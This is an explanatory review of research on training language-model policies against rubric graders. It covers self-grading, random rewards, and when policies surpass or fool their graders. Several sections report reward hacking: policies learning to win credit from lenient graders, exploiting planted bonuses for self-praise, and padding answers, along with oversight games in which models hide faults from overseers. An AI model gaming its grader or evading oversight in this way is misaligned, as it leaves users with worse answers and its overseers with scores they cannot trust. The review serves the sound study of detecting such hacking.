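The same policy was trained with larger graders for comparison. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 applied the rubrics in the final tests, which covered health conversations and medical, academic and science questions.

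| Model | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, untrained | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Trained with its own copy as grader | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5 7B as grader | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 |
| Trained with Llama 3.1 8B as grader | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 |
| Trained with Qwen3 30B as grader | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 |
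| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 45.5 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 53.6 |

The policy graded by a copy of itself scored 7 to 14 points higher than its grader at answering questions. The gains fell to 4 to 10 points when a different model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, applied the test rubrics. Replacing the copy with a grader twenty times its size improved the results by at most 1.4 points.

The table also includes scores for Llama 3.1 8B's own answers, so the small policy it trained can be compared with a stronger grader. That policy scored below Llama on all four tests, by less than two points on HealthBench but by about twenty on RaR-Medicine. Although Llama answered far better than a copy of the small policy did, the policy it trained was no better overall than the one trained by the copy. This would be expected if the grader contributes only marks and the knowledge has to come from the rubric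 and the policy. When Llama was itself the policy and graded its own answers, its score on RaR-Medicine rose from 54.9 to 62.1. In these runs, the policy's size seems to have limited the result much more than the grader's size did.

It is less clear how much the answers improved. The tests use the same kind of rubric as the training, so some of the gain may come from covering more rubric items. On GPQA-Diamond, a policy trained with *Grad2Reward* on science rubrics scored 26.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Physicians or stronger models also wrote many of the rubrics, so the policy did not surpass its grader using only information from the two models.

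### Research plans graded with a hidden rubric

The most thorough test of self-grading is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), in which Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. They used a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader, because carrying out a plan is a slow way to check it and a frontier model would have no stronger grader. Human experts then compared the plans the model wrote before and after training.

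The rubrics came from published papers. For each paper, Llama 4 Maverick described the problem the researchers faced, listed features that a good plan would need, and summarised the paper's solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the best example from each paper and cut its rubric to ten criteria. One problem is to automatically improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some criteria repeat requirements from the problem, such as full automation, while others come only from the paper, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

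The policy is given the problem but not the rubric. The grader is given both, along with the summarised solution and seven general guidelines on matters such as overlooked flaws, vague proposals and needless cost. Goel and colleagues instructed the grader to list the plan's weaknesses first, because models small enough to run locally were too lenient without this step. For each criterion, the grader then names any guideline that the relevant part of the plan violates. A criterion counts as met only if there are no violations, and the reward is the share of criteria met. Plans longer than 750 words lose a full point, so the policy can't raise its score simply by writing more.

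A model was trained on 6,872 machine-learning problems, and 25 experts then compared its plans for 100 new problems with the starting model's plans. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes set aside for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgements (± 5.3 points). When all three agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the starting model's twice. The trained model's plans had an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the starting model's.

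The starting model was also the grader, so this is direct evidence that the policy surpassed its grader at writing plans. Experts compared the plans as wholes, rather than another model scoring them with a checklist. The improvement in rating is modest, however. Most of the experts' judgements favoured the trained model for meeting the requirements (77.1%), soundness (72.5%) and likely results (73.4%), but only 43.7% favoured it for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility.

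The low figure for feasibility probably comes from a weakness in the grader. During training, the grader's marks for cost and effort kept improving, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated the plans as getting worse on the same criterion. The policy got worse where the grader's judgement was poor, whereas a policy that had surpassed its grader as a judge would have improved in ways the grader couldn't detect.

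#### Did stronger evaluators agree?

Goel and colleagues trained two further policies, one on medical papers and one on preprints from eight subjects, from physics to economics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the plans against the hidden rubrics. On average across the three evaluators, each trained policy met more criteria in its own field than the starting model did, with relative gains of about 10–15%. The medical policy also improved on machine learning and on the preprints, so some of what it learned was not specific to medicine.

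The evaluators disagreed much more when choosing the better plan overall. The table shows how often each preferred the trained model.

| Field | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Preprints | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Claude chose the starting model's plans in about seven out of ten cases outside machine learning. Its judgments may deserve less weight, because on the machine-learning problems it agreed with the experts' majority only half the time, while GPT-5 agreed 75.3% of the time. But no experts judged the medical or preprint plans. The evidence that the policy surpassed its grader is therefore strong for machine learning and mixed for the other fields.

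Even the machine-learning result depended partly on a stronger model. The grader's scores rose throughout training, so they gave no reason to choose an earlier version, but after about 120 steps Claude's scores for the same plans no longer rose with them. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, which Claude had scored highest on a separate set of problems.

#### What a larger grader added

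Runs with a smaller policy, of 4 billion parameters, show how much the grader's size mattered. Before training, the policy met 12.0% of the criteria, as judged by Claude. With a frozen copy of itself as the grader, it reached 21.7%, so it too learned to give better answers than its grader. The 30B grader brought it to 23.3%, although that run was twice as long. Removing the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point then raised the score to 29.7%, a much larger gain than from changing the grader.

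The best result required both parts of the grading instructions. The policy reached 20.9% when the grader had only the general guidelines, and 19.8% when the grader had only the criteria from the paper and didn't check them against the guidelines. Each part alone gave roughly half of the full gain.

Llama 4 Maverick, which wrote the rubrics, was worse at answering the questions than the policy. Without access to the papers, Maverick met 13% of the criteria on the preprint problems, averaged over the eight subjects, while the policy met 27% before training and 31% afterwards. Maverick could still write useful rubrics for the policy because it worked from the finished papers, which contained researchers' knowledge that the policy and grader lacked.

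The trained 4B policy also met more of the criteria than Maverick's summaries of the papers' solutions, which met 24.1%. In a narrow sense, it surpassed Maverick on the rubrics Maverick had written. But Goel and colleagues found that the summaries left out important details, and they did not ask experts to compare the policy's plans with what the papers' researchers had done.

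## What does the policy take from its grader to new questions?

Goel and colleagues trained a policy that wrote better research plans than its grader did on problems outside the policy's training set. On a new problem, the policy has neither the grader nor the rubric, so anything it learned from them must be something it can apply without them.

A reward only selects among the policy's own answers, so a policy can surpass its grader by using knowledge the grader lacks. If the policy can explain why too much bicarbonate is dangerous but seldom does, a grader that only checks for a warning can lead it to give that explanation more often. The policy may also fail to gain knowledge the grader has. A grader may be able to identify the right dose for a rare condition, but it cannot reward that dose if the policy never proposes it.

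### What carried over in 814 training runs

Yue and Vance measured how much of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions. They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained a policy on 750 questions from one of three public collections and tested it on about 750 others. On the test, a right answer scored 100, "I don't know" 50 and a wrong answer 0.

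The graders included an answer key and five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters that saw only the question and the answer being graded. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also graded without a reference answer, while another grader could read one.

A grader's mistakes about individual answers hardly carry over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern that a policy could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

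Correct verdicts carried over almost as little. For comparison, Yue and Vance had each untrained policy answer every new question 32 times and take a vote. It abstained on the questions where its answers agreed least, as often as the trained policy abstained. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose grader saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above, but neither advantage was statistically clear. Training had mostly taught the policies to do in one attempt what they could already do by voting over 32 attempts.

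Policies trained with these three graders corrected 1.5 to 2.0 answers in every hundred and changed 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Policies trained without any outside knowledge also changed answers in both directions. After allowing for those changes, the graders' knowledge improved results by 0.4 to 1.2 answers in every hundred.

The form of an answer carried over much better, since a policy can reply to any question in a full sentence, but a fact about one question is of little use for the next. When trained with a grader based on OLMo, an open model family, Llama began answering one collection of questions in full sentences, about twice as long as its earlier answers. It then correctly answered about a third of the questions it used to get wrong. Yue and Vance read fourteen of these answers and found that most were real corrections, though the audit had accepted a few under a lenient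 reading.

### How a dozen verdicts cost a whole category

Graders about the same size as the policy accepted many wrong answers at their normal setting, so the policies trained with them learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore made the graders stricter. At the strictest setting, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The Llama grader, at its strictest, rejected any answer it rated less than about 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely to be correct.

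Llama's training set included 17 questions about the capitals of former states. It answered 12 correctly, but the strict grader rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to questions about 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including those of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still answered for nearly all present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it still knew most of them.

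The table gives Llama's results on PopQA, the collection that contained these questions.

| Grader | Llama's test score | Known former-state capitals it refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Sonnet | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen 9B, shown the reference answer | 85.9 | 0% |
| Qwen 9B, normal setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen 9B, accepts 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
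| Qwen 9B, accepts 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

To confirm the cause, they copied another strict grader's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve correct answers. Llama refused 31% of the unseen questions about capitals of former states when the copy rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four and 97% when it rejected all of them. With a more lenient copy that accepted as many answers as the answer key, changing the same twelve verdicts raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

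The policy also distinguished former-state capitals from present-day ones more sharply than its grader did, almost as a rule. At the strictest setting, the OLMo grader rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama had named correctly and 46% of the present-day ones. The policy trained with that grader refused 89% and 5%, respectively. Across four strict graders, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own grader would have accepted.

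A grader's ignorance only partly explains why it rejects right answers. On another collection, the Qwen grader could answer most of the questions on which it rejected a right answer (67% for Llama's answers and 81% for Qwen's). Combining graders didn't help, because they tended to reject the same answers. With a majority vote of five graders, set to be equally strict, the two policies still lost 85% and 95% of the category. The loss is also easy to miss, because a policy trained with a strict grader abstained about as often overall as one trained with equally strict random rejections.

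In these results, gaps in the grader's knowledge of individual answers barely limit the policy, because little of that knowledge would have transferred to new questions anyway. But the grader's uncertainty about a recognisable kind of question can make the policy perform worse than the grader, and even worse than it did before training.

### Training on the policy's own vote

If the grader's knowledge adds so little, a policy might do without an outside grader. Yue and Vance tested this by having each untrained policy answer every training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, they used that answer as the key, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key, averaged over two policies and three collections. They refused to answer only about one in ten of the questions about capitals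 of former states.

That average slightly overstates how well the vote did. On one collection, the answer key accepted only exact wordings and rejected 37–39% of right answers, so training on it left Llama slightly worse than before. On the other two, the vote was about 1.2 points behind the key. Most of that gap came from Qwen on trivia questions, where the policy was overconfident and its most common answer reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of its 32 samples agreed. A higher cutoff fixed this, but choosing one requires some labelled questions. Policies trained with better graders also beat the vote, by 2.0 points with Sonnet and by 3.1 points when the grader saw the reference answer.

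Fixing the votes before training probably matters. Shafayat and colleagues recomputed the majority answer as their policy changed, so the policy could earn full reward by giving the same answer every time. When their run collapsed, the policy produced nearly random text followed by the same answer to every problem.

Yue and Vance's experiments differ from rubric training. They used no rubrics, the answers were a few words long, and the main policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A strong penalty also kept the policies close to their starting point. With the penalty, 8–17% of the answers to new questions changed. Without it, 22–94% changed, and Llama's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 38.6% in two runs with a lenient grader. Yue and Vance also looked at open-ended requests, but the graders' rejections did not cluster in any category, so they could not test whether a tendency to reject one category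 would spread.

If the pattern holds for rubrics, a policy rewarded for giving the figure of 150 milliequivalents would mostly give it only for that patient, while one rewarded for explaining a treatment's risks would do so for other patients too. Rubrics for thousands of different questions would then mainly teach the policy what they have in common. A grader that kept rejecting one kind of sound advice could do far more harm than its overall accuracy suggests.

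### Why random rewards sometimes help

A policy can improve even when its grader rewards answers at random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. With wrong or random rewards, Llama and OLMo models trained the same way gained little or got worse.

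If a grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, it doesn't push the policy towards right ones on average, so the gain must come from something else. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote Python code to work through problems, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards.

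They suggest that random rewards favour such habits because GRPO has a limit that stops an update from raising a token's probability by much more than 20%. A token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002, so the limit favours whatever the model already does often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model. Runs without it often improved too, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

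Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) makes this case, and Gupta and Joshi summarise the evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in which this kind of training switches Qwen models from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

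Memorisation cannot be the whole story, because random rewards have also helped on newly generated problems. Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because chance rewards fewer wrong answers. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right, they put the expected loss from random marking at

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when fourteen are right. Random marks give right answers no advantage on average, so the loss is just the full signal a perfect grader would have provided. It shows that strong models have less to lose, but not where their improvement comes from.

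The newest account, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compares two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more selective data. The researchers trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On new arithmetic problems, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what each version could already do.

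In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens, the best run improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The policy cannot have learned any solutions from this training, so it must have become better at using an ability it already had.

These gains are unreliable, though. Mao and colleagues tried random rewards on twelve later versions of the model, and the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with only three versions gaining more than 10. For the version from the end of pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for random ones. The gains also depend on the training questions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language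 Models*, reproduced the Qwen gains with 100 mathematics prompts, but 10,000 varied chat prompts brought almost no improvement. With 100 mathematics prompts, an OLMo 3 model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%.

A higher test score after training therefore doesn't show by itself that the policy learned anything from the grader's marks. The weak-grader results should be read with some caution, since many of those policies were Qwen models. It isn't known, though, whether random rewards would help with medical answers or research plans. A control run that shuffled the grader's marks among the answers in each group would show how much of the gain depended on the marks.

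### Does longer training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Accurate rewards might give a model new abilities, whereas random rewards can only draw out what it can already do. The usual test, which Qi and colleagues applied to self-training, checks whether the model can solve more problems when allowed many attempts at each, or has only become more reliable on a single attempt.

Recent results mostly show that training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts before training and 19 afterwards, so the team cancelled a longer run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had failed before training and solved afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. In a related experiment,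 another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper counts this as a modest improvement in reasoning, but greater reliability could also explain the increase.

Factual knowledge shows much the same pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three families of models for correct short answers and improved their recall of facts outside the training set by a relative 27% or so. That is far more than the one answer in a hundred that Yue and Vance attribute to a grader's knowledge. Yue and Vance also rewarded abstention and kept their policies close to their starting points, which could matter. Like Yue and Vance, Yang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made correct but unlikely answers more likely and added few new facts.

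The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that training cannot reach an answer to which the model gives zero probability. This is an argument for a firm limit, but in principle it rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The practical obstacle is that a policy may never write a correct answer during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the problems a model most needs to learn from then produce no reward, and argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can solve this.

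Rubrics offer another way round the obstacle because they can give partial credit. Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. One solution factors the equation, counts the pairs that satisfy each factor (51 and 67) and subtracts one because both counts include (0, 0), which leaves 117. A reward for the final answer gives no credit to an attempt that does everything except the subtraction, and training with this reward raised the model's success rate from 3.9% to only 10.2%. When a grader model instead gave credit for each of five parts of the correct solution, the success rate reached 92.2%, and some successful solutions combined steps in new ways.

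This grader was in effect applying a rubric, so the experiment suggests that rubric training can take a policy well past what it could reliably do before. The untrained model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts, so the result doesn't show that training can create an ability from nothing. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, partial credit raised its reward, but it never solved the problem. They also trained and tested the model on the same problem, using a list of steps from its known solution. For an unsolved problem, the rubric's author would have to know which steps lead towards an answer before a grader could reward them.

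## When does the policy learn to fool its grader?

Training against an imperfect grader often helps at first and then does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this before rubric training became common. They trained language models against small reward models that had learned to imitate a larger one, then scored the results with the larger one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the gain in the larger model's score followed

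$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

This curve rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their policies peaked later and higher. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### A weak and a strong grader on the same questions

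Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this turning point in rubric training. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each set, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and once with gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. The panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between the panel's score and the grader's comes from their verdicts and not from the rubric.

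The table shows how four possible graders compared with the panel's majority on the untrained policy's medical answers.

| Grader | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to 100%, so they are shares of all criteria, not of the unmet or met ones. The panel judged that the untrained policy met roughly 30% of the criteria, so GPT-4o-mini would have accepted about 15% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 23% of the met ones. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 accepted more than half of the unmet criteria, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b was almost as accurate as a model six times its size.

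To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the grader accepted at one checkpoint but had not accepted at the previous one, and asked how many of these new credits the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the grader newly accepts ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

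With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

A rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of hacking than a high rate, because a grader makes some mistakes that the policy did nothing to provoke. By the same rough estimate as before, GPT-4o-mini was wrong about 31% of the time when it accepted a medical criterion before training, and gpt-oss-120b about 15% of the time. The exploitation rate for gpt-oss-120b, the stronger grader, therefore stayed close to its ordinary error rate, while the rate for GPT-4o-mini rose to about twice its own.

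HealthBench scores for the two medical policies show what this did to the answers. GPT-4.1 graded them on 1,000 questions.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

For the first 200 steps, the weak grader was almost as useful as the strong one. After that, the policy trained with the weak grader slowly got worse, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving until about step 350. The weak grader's policy lost only about a fifth of its gain by these scores (a quarter, according to the paper) and still finished well above its starting point. Each setting had only one run, so the peak could easily come at a different step in another run.

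### What the grader let through

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and sorted them by cause. Three kinds of error were about equally common, and the rubric for the man with acidosis can illustrate each.

In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. The bicarbonate rubric, for example, asks for accurate use of the patient's weight, pH and other values. A grader making this mistake would accept an answer that used only the weight.

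In 34.6% of cases, the grader acted as if the answer had said something it hadn't. For example, one rubric requires the answer to explain why the first correction should be partial. An answer that gives the smaller dose without a reason might still get the credit, because the grader fills in the reason itself.

In the remaining 29.4%, the grader matched the topic or a related idea instead of the specific claim. For example, it would accept a general paragraph about acidosis as saying that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis.

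The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently wrote more and more answers that came close enough to meeting a criterion to pass a lenient grader, rather than discovering a special trick. GPT-5.4 described each mistake and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, so the categories are probably tidier than the mistakes were.

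### Which weaknesses the policy finds first

An ordinary training run involves many grader weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell when the policy found any one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted a known weakness in the grader. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a 27-billion-parameter grader that scored answers against the rubric. A second copy of the grader added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus instead of the rubric.

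The experiments tested four features on medical questions and four on instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance, so the bonus had little to reinforce.

When hacking starts seems to depend on whether the feature is already associated with good or bad answers. For the first 60 steps of each run, before any hacking, the researchers divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. When the ratio was between 0.5 and 0.6, meaning the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers, hacking began after step 450. When it was between 0.9 and 1.1, hacking began between steps 68 and 116. Ordinary training on the rubric discourages a feature that is associated with bad answers,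 which delays its discovery. With only six runs, the pattern is only suggestive, but it agrees with what Egashira and colleagues found when they planted trigger words in an arithmetic checker.

The policy also has to be able to perform the trick. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time but the format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly after the policy discovered it.

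Some of the planted weaknesses made the policy much worse. Training without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The grader was more than six times the policy's size, so a policy doesn't need to be larger than its grader to fool it, at least when exploiting the weakness earns such a large bonus.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

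In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak grader's scores kept rising to the end and gave no sign of trouble. The panel's scores did reveal the problem, but three frontier models must check every criterion at every checkpoint to produce them. The paper proposes a signal that requires less computation, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubric.

The policy first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt, so that it knows what the grader will look for. The researchers then compute how probable those answers are for the same policy without the rubric. If $o$ is such an answer, $x$ the question, $C$ the rubric and $\ell$ the average log-probability per token, the gap is

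$$\Delta = \text{mean}\,\bigl[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\bigr]$$

If the average is −0.4 with the rubric and −0.7 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A value near zero means the policy now answers a question without the rubric much as it would with it, which is what rubric training is supposed to achieve. If the policy instead learns to satisfy a careless grader, there is no reason to expect $\Delta$ to move toward zero.

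In each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely during training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under both weak graders, the gap stopped narrowing partway through, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Across the weak-grader medical run and its repeats with larger policies, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points of panel score, while stopping where the training reward peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

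The same measurements show that the policy had learned little of the rubric. The panel scored the untrained policy at 75% with the medical rubric in its prompt and 25% without it. The best checkpoint trained under the weak grader scored 38% without the rubric, so training had closed about a quarter of the gap between the untrained policy's two scores.

The signal cannot show when following the rubric makes answers worse, because its target is an answer that follows the rubric.

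### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

That seems to have happened under the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical policy's answers with the untrained policy's on 500 questions. The panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse.

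| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. The rubrics are the likely reason. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of rewarding criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalising criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers that met more of the rewarding criteria also made more claims, and because the proportion of false claims barely changed, they contained more false ones.

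Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing the cause, because its training task lets a program compute the quality of every explanation exactly. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the program identified which ones decided the outcome. A good explanation named those features and no others.

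Arunkumar and colleagues tested a grader that gave credit for every deciding feature an explanation named but took nothing off for irrelevant ones, much like a rubric that only lists what to include. The policy learned to name more features. The grader's score reached 0.974 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Two policies trained from the same starting point on the exact score reached 0.871 on average. Another grader that did not penalise padding led to the same behaviour, and the researchers repeated that experiment in ten further settings. Training with this grader gave worse results than training on the exact score in all ten settings, and clearly worse results in seven, although the size of the gap varied. Random grading errors only weakened the learning, and a language model used as a grader worked about as well as the exact score.

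The medical result needs some qualification because the instructions for judging without a rubric favoured the untrained policy's short answers, and no doctors took part. Under these instructions, the panel had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which are reasonable priorities for medical advice. The disagreement was much smaller on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained policy on 57% of these questions, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The HealthBench rubrics also put more weight on faults (22.5%), and the answers lengthened less.

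In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, which penalised long research plans, experts also preferred the trained policy's plans. Training on rubrics therefore does not have to make a policy's answers needlessly long.

A better grader reduced the damage. GPT-5.4's overall rating of the medical answers fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the rating fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But a grader that applies an incomplete rubric perfectly will still push the policy to fill its answers with whatever the rubric lists.

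### The grader's ability or its distance from the policy?

A stronger grader was harder to fool. This may be because it is good at telling whether a criterion is met, or because it is further ahead of the policy. In the second case, any grader will fail once the policy has improved enough. That possibility is much more worrying for a policy meant to surpass its grader.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide the usual model of distance. They had language models play games in which one model tries to get something past another, for instance by hiding a fault in a program that the other inspects. As in chess, each model gets an Elo rating for its skill, with separate ratings for deceiving ($E_H$) and for overseeing ($E_G$). The overseer wins with probability

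$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points reduces it to 9%. Only the difference matters.

These ratings measure skill at only one game, though, and that skill may not rise at the same rate as general ability. Suppose the overseer has general ability $g$ and the deceiver has $h$, and their ratings rise linearly with general ability, with slopes $m_G$ and $m_H$. The overseer's rating minus the deceiver's is then a constant plus $m_G g - m_H h$. This difference depends only on the gap $g - h$ if the slopes are equal, and only on $g$ if $m_H$ is zero.

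Engels and colleagues found that greater capability helped the deceiver more in some games and the overseer more in others. In the programming game, more capable models were much better at planting faults but hardly better at detecting them. In debates, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Their model therefore doesn't settle whether a policy will learn to fool a rubric grader, because nobody has measured how quickly each side improves with capability in that setting. The AIs in their experiments also deceived because they were instructed to, whereas a policy in training drifts towards whatever earns reward.

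#### A grader that the policy overtakes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state the distance view directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*: hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen grader. The grader read the question and the solution and judged whether the final answer was correct, without seeing the right answer.

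The grader could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that, soon overtook it, and peaked at 72.6%, about six points above the grader, with no rubric or reference answer to help. The same policy reached 77.3% with an answer key.

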